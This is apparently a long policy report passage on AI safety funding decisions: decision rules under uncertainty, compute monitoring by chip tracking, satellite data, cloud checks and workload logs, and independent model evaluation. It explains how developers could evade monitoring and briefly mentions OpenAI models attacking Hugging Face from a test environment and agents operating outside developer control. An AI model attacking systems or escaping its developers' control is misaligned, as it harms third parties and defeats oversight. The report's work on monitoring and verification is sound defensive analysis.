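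R(x, s) = (largest u(y, s) over all options y) − u(x, s)

choose x to minimise the largest R(x, s) over all s

The best payoffs are 10 if the developer keeps its word and 9 if it doesn't. Subtracting each payoff from the best one in its column gives the regrets.

| Option | Regret if word kept | Regret if word broken | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the developer's own safety programme | 0 | 11 | 11 |
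| Audit by permission | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Audit by right | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Assume the worst and halt | 9 | 0 | 9 |

This rule also selects audit by right. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the rule to climate policy, comparing each candidate policy with the best one for each version of a climate and economic model. Britain's electricity system operator has used it to recommend how much generating capacity the country should secure.

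**Satisficing.** The word, which the economist Herbert Simon made popular, means settling for an outcome that is good enough. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend deciding what counts as good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. With t as the threshold, the rule is:

choose x to maximise the number of situations in which u(x, s) ≥ t

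If the government wants at least 5 points, audit by right is the only option that scores that many in both columns. This is true for any threshold above 2 and up to 6. At a threshold of 7, each option reaches the threshold in exactly one column, so the rule rates them equally. The government therefore has to justify the threshold as well as the payoffs.

These rules all rank audit by right first because of the scores in the table. If lawsuits kept inspectors from using that right for years and audit by right scored only 1 and 4, maximin and minimax regret would both rank audit by permission first.

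### Weaknesses of worst-case rules

Maximin can make a decision depend on a situation that the decision hardly affects. Suppose the government adds a third column for a disaster caused by a developer in another country, beyond the reach of its laws. All four options score badly there: −19 for funding the domestic developer's safety programme, whose published research helps a little abroad, −20 for either kind of audit, and −21 for a halt. Under maximin, the government now chooses the developer's own programme, because its worst outcome, −19, is the least bad. The government gives up 9 points of protection against a domestic breach to gain one point in a disaster it can barely influence.

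Minimax regret avoids this. The regrets in the new column are only 0, 1, 1 and 2, so audit by right remains the choice. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as a main reason for planners to prefer regret. They also compared the two rules on problems with three options and two equally likely situations, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was about 0.343 when they applied the worst-case rule to costs and 0.329 when they applied it to regrets. This advantage is small, and it may not carry over to real choices, where costs are not random.

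Both rules can rank two options as equal when one is clearly better. If a second version of audit by right scored 6 and 8, it would be better than the original after a breach and no worse otherwise. But its lowest payoff would still be 6 and its largest regret still 4, so both rules would rank the two versions equally. Discarding dominated options before applying either rule avoids this problem.

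A harder problem is that a few extreme scenarios usually decide the result. Anderson and Zachary examined the British electricity operator's 2015 recommendation, which drew on 19 scenarios for a future winter. The two most extreme determined the answer, 47.8 gigawatts, and the other 17 could have varied a good deal without changing it. In 2021 the government's panel of technical experts raised concerns about how extreme the deciding scenarios were. Planners who use such a rule argue about which extreme scenarios to include instead of about probabilities. In AI policy, someone who wanted a halt could add a scenario in which a developer deceives everyone and causes a catastrophe, and someone who opposed inspection could add one in which inspectors leak a model to a hostile state.

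Minimax regret can also lead to odd choices when a funder is buying several measures at once. In an example adapted from Anderson and Zachary, each of two independent safety measures wastes 3 points if the developer keeps its word, and leaving either one out loses 4 points if it doesn't. Each measure is worth buying when considered alone, since a regret of 3 is smaller than a regret of 4. But when the two are considered together, buying both risks a regret of 6, buying neither risks 8, and buying just one risks at most 4. The rule therefore selects one, although the measures don't interfere with each other and the case for each is identical. A funder maximizing expected value would buy both if p were below 4/7 and neither if it were above.

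### How an extra option changes the choice

The most serious flaw of minimax regret is menu dependence, which means that adding or removing an option can change which of the other options the rule picks. *Decisions Under Ignorance*, a university problem set, describes a diner who chooses in the same way. Offered chocolate cake, lemon cake and ice cream, the diner picks the chocolate cake, then switches to lemon when the waiter says the ice cream has run out.

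Now suppose the government considers a fifth option, which is to approve without inspection any developer that has signed a pledge. This option scores 16 if the developer keeps its word, because useful products arrive sooner and nobody pays for inspection. It scores −10 if the developer breaks its word. The best payoff in the first column rises from 10 to 16, and every other option's regret in that column rises by 6.

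| Option | Regret if word kept | Regret if word broken | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the developer's own safety programme | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| Audit by permission | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Audit by right | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Assume the worst and halt | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Wave through any developer that has pledged | 0 | 19 | 19 |

Minimax regret now selects audit by permission, even though neither kind of audit has changed and the rule ranks the new option last. Maximin also ranks the new option last but still selects audit by right. Expected value selects the new option if p is above 17/27, or about 63%, so a confident optimist could reasonably want it. But adding the new option never changes how expected value ranks the two audits.

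A new option can have this effect only if it is the best in at least one situation. A proposal that scored 7 and −10 would leave all the regrets unchanged. The new option's payoff after a breach doesn't affect the choice between the audits, so its sponsor can admit that it would be disastrous then and still change the result. The result depends on the promised gain in the first column. A figure between 13 and 19 moves the choice from audit by right to audit by permission, and one between 19 and 29 moves it to the developer's own programme. Above 29, the rule selects the new option, despite its −10 after a breach.

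A company that dislikes compulsory inspection can therefore influence the choice by proposing a very permissive scheme with optimistic estimates of its benefits, even if the government rejects the scheme. Anderson and Zachary warn of such gaming when a planner chooses among projects that firms submit. They prove that any option that is strictly the best in some situation can be made the minimax regret choice by adding another option with suitable payoffs.

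They suggest measuring regret against the median option in each situation instead of the best, because one extravagant claim moves the median less. In this example, the change limits the manipulation but does not prevent it. With four options, the median version selects audit by right. Adding the fifth switches the selection to audit by permission, which is now exactly at the median of both columns. Raising the promised gain from 16 to 20 or 200 has no further effect.

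Some theorists accept menu dependence. If waving developers through is possible, a government that rejects it gives up a larger gain than before, and may have to explain that to voters. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by Lempert and colleagues at RAND, favoured regret partly because decision-makers want strategies that won't look foolish in retrospect. *Tough enough?*, by Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), argues that avoiding menu dependence should count for much more, and recommends satisficing with a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 5 points, audit by right remains the only option that succeeds in both columns, whatever else anyone proposes. If the threshold were instead a limit of 5 points of regret, audit by right would meet it before the new proposal and fail it afterwards.

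They have a second reason for a fixed threshold, which applies to catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if they discovered that no policy could have prevented it, in which case regret would be zero. A funder that looks only at regret could miss that every option on its list leaves an intolerable risk and that it needs to find better ones.

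Menu dependence matters less if the funder fixes the options before anyone estimates the payoffs, and then repeats the calculation with each option removed in turn. If the choice depends on an option the funder would never adopt, minimax regret is a poor guide to that decision.

### The Bayesian objection

Many decision theorists would say that the funder should not use these rules. On the Bayesian view, a funder who is unsure of p should start with its best estimate, called a prior, revise it as evidence comes in and maximise expected value. Savage gave the best-known argument for this. Three years after publishing the regret rule, he proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain plausible consistency conditions must act as if maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities.

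Anderson and Zachary consider rules that rank three or more options by their regrets, where larger regrets never improve an option's rank and small changes in regret have only small effects. They prove that if such a rule's ranking of two options never depends on a third, the rule is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A funder who uses a rule of this kind must therefore accept either menu dependence or probabilities. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) treats the menu dependence of minimax regret as well known and builds a version of the rule that accepts it.

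The five-option table illustrates the Bayesian complaint. Minimax regret selected audit by permission, although that option is not the best at any value of p, so a government could not defend the choice with any estimate of how likely the developer was to keep its word. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote, advises climate policymakers to "stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded" and do their best with the probabilities.

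One reply is that the people who have to agree on a policy have different priors. A developer's lobbyist may put p at 90% and a campaigner at 10%, and the record of kept and broken promises is too thin to bring their estimates together. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* warns that policy can end in gridlock under deep uncertainty because the parties cannot agree on assumptions. But they may not need to agree on p. With the original four options, anyone whose estimate is between 29% and 69% can support audit by right, though the lobbyist and the campaigner would both still object.

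Mogensen and Thorstad's case for robustness is that a policy that is best under one's best guess may be poor, or even catastrophic, under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. The developer's own programme scores 0.75 of a point more than audit by right at p = 75%, but 2.5 points less if the true figure is 50%.

A Bayesian can reasonably respond that someone who finds 50% and 75% equally credible can average them to 62.5%, and expected value then also selects audit by right. Doubts about a probability can usually be incorporated into the probability this way. So the disagreement reply is strong when several parties must decide together, but much weaker for a single foundation that answers only to its own board.

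Another reply is that the table's two columns and eight guesses leave out most of what will determine the outcome. A funder who picks the option with the highest expected value will also tend to pick the one whose payoffs it has overestimated most. This is similar to overfitting in statistics, where a method follows the errors in its data so closely that it performs worse on new cases. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that when a simplified problem may not capture reality, it can make sense to aim for a satisfactory result within it, even for someone who ultimately wants the best one. Engineers do something similar when they build a bridge to hold several times the load they expect.

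This seems right, but satisficing relies on the same eight guesses. Mogensen and Thorstad also observe that these methods are too recent for anyone to have seen how long-term policies based on them turn out.

### Equal odds and the number of columns

A funder with no idea how likely the developer is to keep its promise might set that probability, p, at 50%. This is the Laplace rule, which gives every situation the same probability. With two columns, one for a kept promise and one for a broken one, the rule selects audit by right, at 6.5 points. But the funder could equally have used five columns, one for each type of developer. If the reliable developer has the payoffs for a kept promise and the other four have the payoffs for a broken one, p falls to 20%. The rule then selects a government halt of the industry, at 7.4 points, over audit by right, at 6.8, only because the analyst divided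 promise-breakers into four types.

Gustafsson argues in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (2022) that every plausible rule has some version of this difficulty. In his proof, option A yields 2 in the first situation and 1 in the second, while option B yields 1 and then 2. With no reason to think either situation is more likely, the two options are equally good. He then splits the second situation into two identical ones, so that A yields 2, 1, 1 and B yields 1, 2, 2. If splitting makes no difference, the options are still equally good.

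Option C has payoffs of 2, 2 and 1. These are B's payoffs in a different order, so C is as good as B, and therefore as good as A. But C is never worse than A and is better in one situation, so it should be preferred to A. At least one of the assumptions must be wrong, and Gustafsson thinks it is the assumption that splitting a situation makes no difference.

Splitting a column does not change how the maximin and minimax regret rules rank options. However, Gustafsson notes that both rules can rank an option no higher than one it dominates, and that minimax regret's ranking of two options can depend on which others are available. Splitting a column does affect satisficing if the funder counts the situations in which an option succeeds, because it changes the count. Mogensen and Thorstad regard such counting as close to assigning the situations equal probabilities. The funder does not need to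 count if an option succeeds in every column, which is a practical reason to look for such an option before arguing about how to weigh the columns.

A funder should separate types of developer only where an investment's payoffs differ between them, as they often do. But an audit by permission works nearly as well with a careless developer as with a reliable one, since both cooperate, so the funder should put the careless developer in the column for kept promises when scoring that option. That column then holds two of the five types. If all five are equally likely, p is 40% and audit by right is again the best option.

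### Developers react to what the funder chooses

All these calculations treat the developer's conduct like tomorrow's weather, as a fact that the funder doesn't know and that the funder's choice doesn't affect. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) gave an early mathematical comparison of rules for choices of this kind. Anderson and Zachary also assume that the decision does not affect the scenarios, but they acknowledge that some planning decisions make the outcomes that favour those decisions more likely.

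A developer can adjust its behavior to the law. It has more reason to keep a promise if it expects an inspector, and less if the government will halt its work regardless. The decision theorists Luce and Raiffa say that the uncertainty in a game comes entirely from the other players' unknown decisions. Analysts study the contest between an inspector and a company that might cheat as an inspection game, in which each side's best choice depends on the other's.

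The payoff table leaves out deterrence because it compares each investment only with spending nothing in the same column. An inspection that deters a company from breaking its promise moves the outcome from the broken-promise column to the kept-promise column. To include that benefit, the funder needs to estimate how much worse a broken promise is than a kept one before any spending. If the difference is 20 points, a breach leaves society at −22 with funding for the developer's own programme and at −13 with audit by right. The payoffs for a kept promise stay at 10 and 6, respectively.

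If the developer has a 75% chance of keeping its word under either option, its own programme scores 2 points and audit by right scores 1.25. If the prospect of inspection raises that chance to 85%, audit by right scores 3.15, well above the developer's own programme. An increase to just above 79% would be enough to put audit by right ahead.

Even a dominant option can be the wrong choice when the choice affects the odds that the company keeps its promise. Suppose a cheaper inspection scheme scores one point more than audit by right in both columns, but announces its visits so far ahead that they don't deter the company from breaking its promise. The chance of a kept promise stays at 75%, and the cheaper scheme's expected score is only 2.25 points, against 3.15 for audit by right, which does deter the company.

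An inspection law can also make a developer less cooperative. A company that regards the law as hostile may stop volunteering information, stick to the letter of its promises or move some of its work abroad. If the law lowered the chance of a kept promise from 75% to 65%, audit by right would yield −0.65, which is 2.65 points worse than funding the developer's own programme at the original odds. Nobody has reliably measured how much such a law would raise or lower that chance, so the funder should try the calculation both ways.

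## Setting up compute monitoring

A developer can withhold its own records, but it cannot train a frontier model without thousands of specialised chips, which other companies make, sell and often house. Much of the evidence in compute monitoring therefore comes from someone other than the developer. ("Compute" is the field's word for the processing power that chips supply.)

### Why outsiders can observe computing hardware

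Very few companies can make a frontier AI chip. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory itself. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that this concentration makes it feasible to follow every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the commonest kind of AI chip.)

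Large numbers of installed chips are also hard to overlook. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, which analysts use as a unit of measurement, draw about 10 megawatts continuously, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes, and need a large cooling plant. A training method, by contrast, is information that an employee can carry out of the building on a memory stick.

Most studies of compute monitoring concern treaties between states that distrust each other, especially the United States and China. A government that monitors companies on its own territory has an easier task because it knows who the developers are and can pass laws that require their suppliers, landlords and electricity companies to hand over records.

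### Estimating the size of a training run

Laws often use the compute that went into a model as a rough sign of how capable it may be. An outsider can estimate the figure from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of the time waiting for data and for one another. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 of them for 60 days, or 5.18 million seconds, at 40% utilisation:

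50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.18 million ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations

This run just exceeds the threshold in California's SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, which the same chips would reach in six days.

An outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates, but not the utilisation, could not tell whether this developer had crossed California's threshold. At 30% utilisation the total falls to 7.8 × 10^25, and at 50% it rises to 1.3 × 10^26. If the developer trained at 8-bit precision, the peak speed would roughly double. Outside estimates can therefore distinguish a 10^26 run from a 10^24 run but cannot prove a narrow breach. Proving one requires seeing the developer's own compute accounts, as a high-level audit would.

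### Chip sales and export records

The least intrusive form of monitoring uses the records that chip makers and exporters already keep of how many chips they sent to each buyer. A regulator who collects these records can estimate the maximum compute available to each buyer. Developers don't have to do anything, and the main cost is staff to compare records from different companies.

Public information alone is enough to trace most frontier AI chips to their owners. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

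Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always show who uses it, because developers rent many of their chips. A sales record may show that Microsoft bought a shipment of chips but not that OpenAI trained models on them.

American exporters already need licences to send advanced chips to China and some other countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts chips bound for American companies in those countries if the government receives certain reports. The government should therefore have a record of an American developer's sites there even when no licence is needed.

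### Satellite images and electricity data

Analysts can use building permits, company documents and satellite images to find a large data centre and learn how big it is and when it will be ready. Utility records can show how much power it draws. None of this requires the developer's consent, though the power records require help from the electricity company. Satellite operators sell images of almost anywhere. Epoch AI already does this work for the largest sites and has located those that house about 15% of the world's frontier chips. Most of the expense is analysts' time.

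The method works best above about 10 megawatts. A building with 10,000 H100s can be as small as 2,000 square metres, but it would need the kind of cooling towers that only 3% of small and medium-sized commercial buildings in the United States have. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

Koopmanschap and Barten take the 10-megawatt figure from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are weak evidence for a detection limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Cryptocurrency mines can be mistaken for data centres in electricity data because they also draw heavy, constant power. US officials have identified 137 such mines.

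How much this matters depends on the threshold. At 40% utilisation, a site with 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations, so analysts can probably find any single site that could reach it faster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a ban on training above 10^24 operations. A site with 1,000 H100s could reach that threshold in a month, and satellites may well miss a site that small.

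Images and power bills also don't show what the chips are doing. If a developer promised to pause training and moved its chips to serving customers, the site would look the same and might use just as much electricity.

### Cloud providers' customer checks

A cloud provider, which rents out computing power, knows who pays for its chips and how many hours each customer uses. Banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and governments can impose similar duties on cloud providers. Under these rules, the developer has to identify itself to its provider, but the provider bears most of the cost, in compliance staff and slower sales.

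The Commerce Department's November rule introduced a version of this for data centres abroad. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these countries include China. The data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

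*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) gives the limit as 12 million points of processing performance and says that data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to comply. Export rules usually calculate these points by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. By that measure, the limit is about 750 H100s, far too few for analysts to detect reliably by satellite.

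Nvidia has begun its own checks on neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia now asks them for customer lists before allocating them any chips. Nvidia has not published the requirements.

A safety regulator could not use either scheme to check whether an American developer is keeping its promises. That would take a law requiring cloud providers to report any customer whose compute use passes a set amount, including use spread over several accounts or sites. The law would also have to deal with developers that have no independent provider. Google trains on chips it designed, in its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself, and Microsoft and Amazon are large investors in OpenAI and Anthropic.

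### Location checks on chips

Software can estimate where a chip is from how quickly it answers a message. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most about 200 kilometres from the server that sent the message. Slow networks can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer.

Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, combines these delays with technical readings from the customer's server, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it may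 not distinguish neighbouring data centres.

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips in government audits. It gave no start date. The software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) and covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count.

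*Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the announcement reversed Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came just before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress. A company can withdraw what it offers under political pressure, so the tool would be more dependable if a law required it.

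The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, would do that for exported chips. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a security mechanism that shows whether someone has diverted a chip to a forbidden destination. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the mechanism could be an inspection, a company's own attestation or a location signal from the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them.

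These options differ greatly in strength. An attestation is another promise, and an inspection can fail if the data centre knows the date. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 mentions only "periodic" audits, which would give a site time to move chips before inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and the Commerce Department could address it by choosing location signals or unannounced visits.

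The bill is close to passing. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill along with two others. One would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. At a hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

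This law only concerns which country a chip is in, so it would not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic had kept a promise about a model trained in Texas. It would help AI safety indirectly, by funding technology and trained officials that a domestic scheme could use later, and by making it harder to assemble a large stock of chips abroad unnoticed.

### Workload logs

A workload log lists the jobs that ran on a group of chips, how many chips each job used and for how long. It can show whether the chips were training models or serving customers, and it gives exact figures that an outside estimate lacks. It could also confirm a pause in training. Developers and cloud companies need such logs to schedule work and bill customers, so producing them costs little. But outsiders must rely on the developer, or a provider that depends on its business, to hand them over, and none of the American chip measures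 described here requires either to do so.

A false log is easy to write, so most of the expense is in checking it. Inspectors can compare the log with measurements of power use and network traffic taken outside the chips. They can also confirm the number of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that within two years inspectors could monitor everything that enters and leaves a data centre, largely with fences and cameras already on site. Cameras inside would show whether anyone had added, removed or altered chips.

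A more demanding check is to rerun part of a declared job on other chips and see whether the results match. The 60-day run in the earlier example takes 72 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the full run would cost $144 million, and rerunning a randomly chosen 1% of it would cost about $1.4 million. That is a lot for a charity but little for the company that paid for the run.

### Hardware-backed proof of what ran

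With hardware-backed proof, an inspector would rely on evidence from the chip instead of the developer's log. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out an early design in which firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer would keep a full record of the training run, and an inspector could later rerun parts of it to check that the resulting weights matched the fingerprints. To disguise a large run as a small one, a developer would need a false record that still produced the right weights, and the design relies on this being too difficult or expensive.

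Two large studies in 2025 built on this idea. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of verification, which combine features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and human sources such as whistleblowers. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and colleagues at Oxford, covers many of the same tools. It also covers limits on the speed of connections between chips, which would make the chips harder to combine for training, and chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed.

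No regulator relies on such a system today. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals in July 2026 and described the solutions as unfinished. The developer would have to admit inspectors or accept new devices in its data centres, chip makers would have to change their products, and older chips without built-in security would need some other check. They also found that researchers have focused more on controlling known chips than on finding unknown ones, although finding unknown chips is likely to fail first as dangerous models come to need less compute.

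### What hardware data misses

A threshold goes out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029, and the Californian law would no longer cover it. Some strong models are already well below that threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that attracted worldwide attention in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

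Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, so proposed thresholds vary a thousandfold. Of the proposed international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four specify a ban. One would set it at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25, and two at 10^27. Given this uncertainty, a law can let a regulator change the threshold without new legislation, and can add a second test based on what models can do or on a company's total compute.

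Developers also improve results by using more compute after training. A model can work on a question for longer, or many copies can work on it together, and none of this adds to the training total. SB 53 counts later rounds of training towards its threshold but not the compute used to run the finished model. The two kinds of work can also be hard to tell apart, because some training methods have the model generate huge numbers of practice answers, which uses the chips much as serving customers does. A monitoring scheme should therefore record all of a developer's large workloads, not just its declared training runs.

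The most serious gap for a funder is that hardware data does not show what a model can do or whether anyone tested it. If a developer had promised to test each new model for biological-weapons risk, logs could show that it had trained one, but the tests take so little compute that it would be easy to miss that they had been skipped. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, a power meter at the data centre would have shown that the chips were busy but could not have shown that safeguards were missing.

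A regulator can still use compute data to know when to ask for test results. If the data shows that a large run has finished, the developer cannot plausibly deny that the model exists.

A determined developer could try to evade monitoring by spreading work over many sites, using chips outside the tracked categories or misdescribing its jobs. Each method takes time and money and increases the number of people who know about the evasion. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think 100,000 would be hard to hide.

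### Objections on privacy, trade secrets and surveillance

Customer checks collect information about people who have done nothing wrong. This objection is strong against schemes with very low thresholds. Scher and colleagues would prohibit groups of more than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of chips, outside monitored facilities, which would affect many universities and small companies. The objection is weaker against a scheme with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Reaching that within a year takes about 8,000 H100s, which would cost roughly $250 million at the same price, and very few organisations have that many. Nvidia's private collection of customer lists is arguably a greater privacy problem than a public register would be, because no published rules govern it.

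Developers have more reason to worry about trade secrets. A detailed log could reveal how a company trains its models and when it plans to release the next one, and a regulator's copy would be a target for spies. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own proposal. To reduce this risk, the developer could keep the logs, give the regulator only fingerprints and totals, and let inspectors read the details on site. Shavit's design follows the same principle, but until something like it works, inspectors will have to see some secrets to check a log thoroughly.

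The objection about state power is the hardest to answer. A government that knows where every chip is, and can switch chips off, could use that power against a company it dislikes or to control who may use AI at all. Koopmanschap and Barten consider their system sufficient partly because an operator could, as a last resort, cut the power to a whole facility from a single point, but an authoritarian government would value the same switch. Scher and colleagues concede some risk of such abuse but think it is smaller than the risk on the present course. Foreign governments are also suspicious. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's protest at the three chip bills in July.

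A monitoring scheme can reduce the danger by separating the power to observe computing from the power to stop it. Counting chips and totaling workloads requires no remote off switch, and a court can decide on any shutdown or penalty. This protects developers less where courts are weak. A funder in such a country might reasonably support only monitoring that uses satellite images and public records, which give the government little it could not already get.

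### Who controls each layer

The table answers the five questions about control for each layer. The answers describe the present situation, except for hardware-backed proof, where they describe the proposals.

| Layer | Evidence | Access | Can end it | Acts on the result | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and export records | Chip makers and exporters | Law | Government | Export authority | Sellers and public budget |
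| Satellite and power data | Satellite firms, utilities, public files | Open market; utilities for power records | Funder | Nobody in particular | Funder |
| Cloud providers' checks | Cloud provider | Export law; chip maker's terms | Government or chip maker | Export authority or chip maker | Providers and their customers |
| Location checks | Chip maker and chip owner | Chip maker's terms | Chip maker | Export authority | Mostly the chip maker |
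| Workload logs | Developer or its cloud provider | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Hardware-backed proof | Chip and inspector | Law or treaty | Government or treaty members | Regulator, if it has the power | Chip makers, developers and public budget |

Workload logs are the only layer that a developer controls at every stage, and the only source available today that shows what the chips were doing. A law that gave inspectors access to the logs and the right to check them against independent measurements would change almost every answer in that row.

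Sales records, satellite images and power data keep most of their value when a developer is deceptive, because the developer does not produce them. They can reveal compute that the developer did not declare, but not what it used that compute for. Reports from an independent cloud provider are nearly as useful. Unchecked logs are useless in this case, and may do harm if a regulator believes them.

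An opportunistic developer is more likely to stay just below a compute threshold, or to describe one training run as two, than to falsify its records. Logs are still useful for monitoring such a developer if the law defines a training run broadly and inspectors check some logs without warning. Checking the location of exported chips hardly affects the developer, since no current rule connects a chip's location to a safety promise.

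Timing matters most with a developer that would give in to pressure. Orders for chips and work on new data centres start long before the resulting model exists, so a regulator can learn from them that competition is about to make a promise hard to keep. The developer may share its logs willingly until that moment, which is a reason to secure access by law beforehand. If the pressure comes from the government itself, official monitors may stop reporting just when the promise fails. Independent groups with satellite images could still report what they found.

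A careless developer benefits from log checks because it may have miscounted its compute and will correct the figure. Satellite images add little here. With a reliable developer, every layer of monitoring is mostly an expense, though sales records and images cost little. Verified logs would also let the company prove that it had kept a promise to stop training.

Hardware-backed proof could in principle work with all five types, because nobody has to trust the developer's account. But it still needs research, and chips already in data centres will stay in use for years. A government that waited for evidence of a developer's deception before paying for the research would probably get the results too late to use against that developer.

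## Setting up independent evaluation

A regulator can learn from compute data that a developer has trained a large model. Someone then has to find out what the model can do and whether the developer handles it as promised. Outsiders can do this in a few days of testing or over years of inspection, but the shorter evaluations work only if the developer is fairly honest.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

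Evaluators test a model by giving it tasks and studying what it does. When they audit a company, they also examine how it decides what to release, who can access the model weights, and how staff use models the company never sells.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done both. In September 2026, it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave it ten business days of access through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Nobody paid METR for the work. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

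Short tests like this may not find the limit of what a model can do. In June, METR (2026) tested the earlier Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, so the tasks could not put an upper bound on its abilities. METR thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but Anthropic had supplied some of the evidence for this.

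Even an accurate test of one product can mislead people about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four ways this happens. Auditors may examine the best-behaved model while a riskier one runs inside the company. The company may change a filter or give the model a new tool after the test. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. And testing the public product's protections reveals little about whether a thief could copy the weights. For example, an evaluator who had tested only the public version of ChatGPT would have had no reason to expect the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test environment.

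Company-level assessment is newer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The pilot examined the AI agents working inside these companies and the risk that the agents would start operating outside their developers' control.

### Four levels of assurance

Since "audit" can mean anything from a questionnaire to a permanent inspectorate, *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Each level includes all the access granted at the levels below it.

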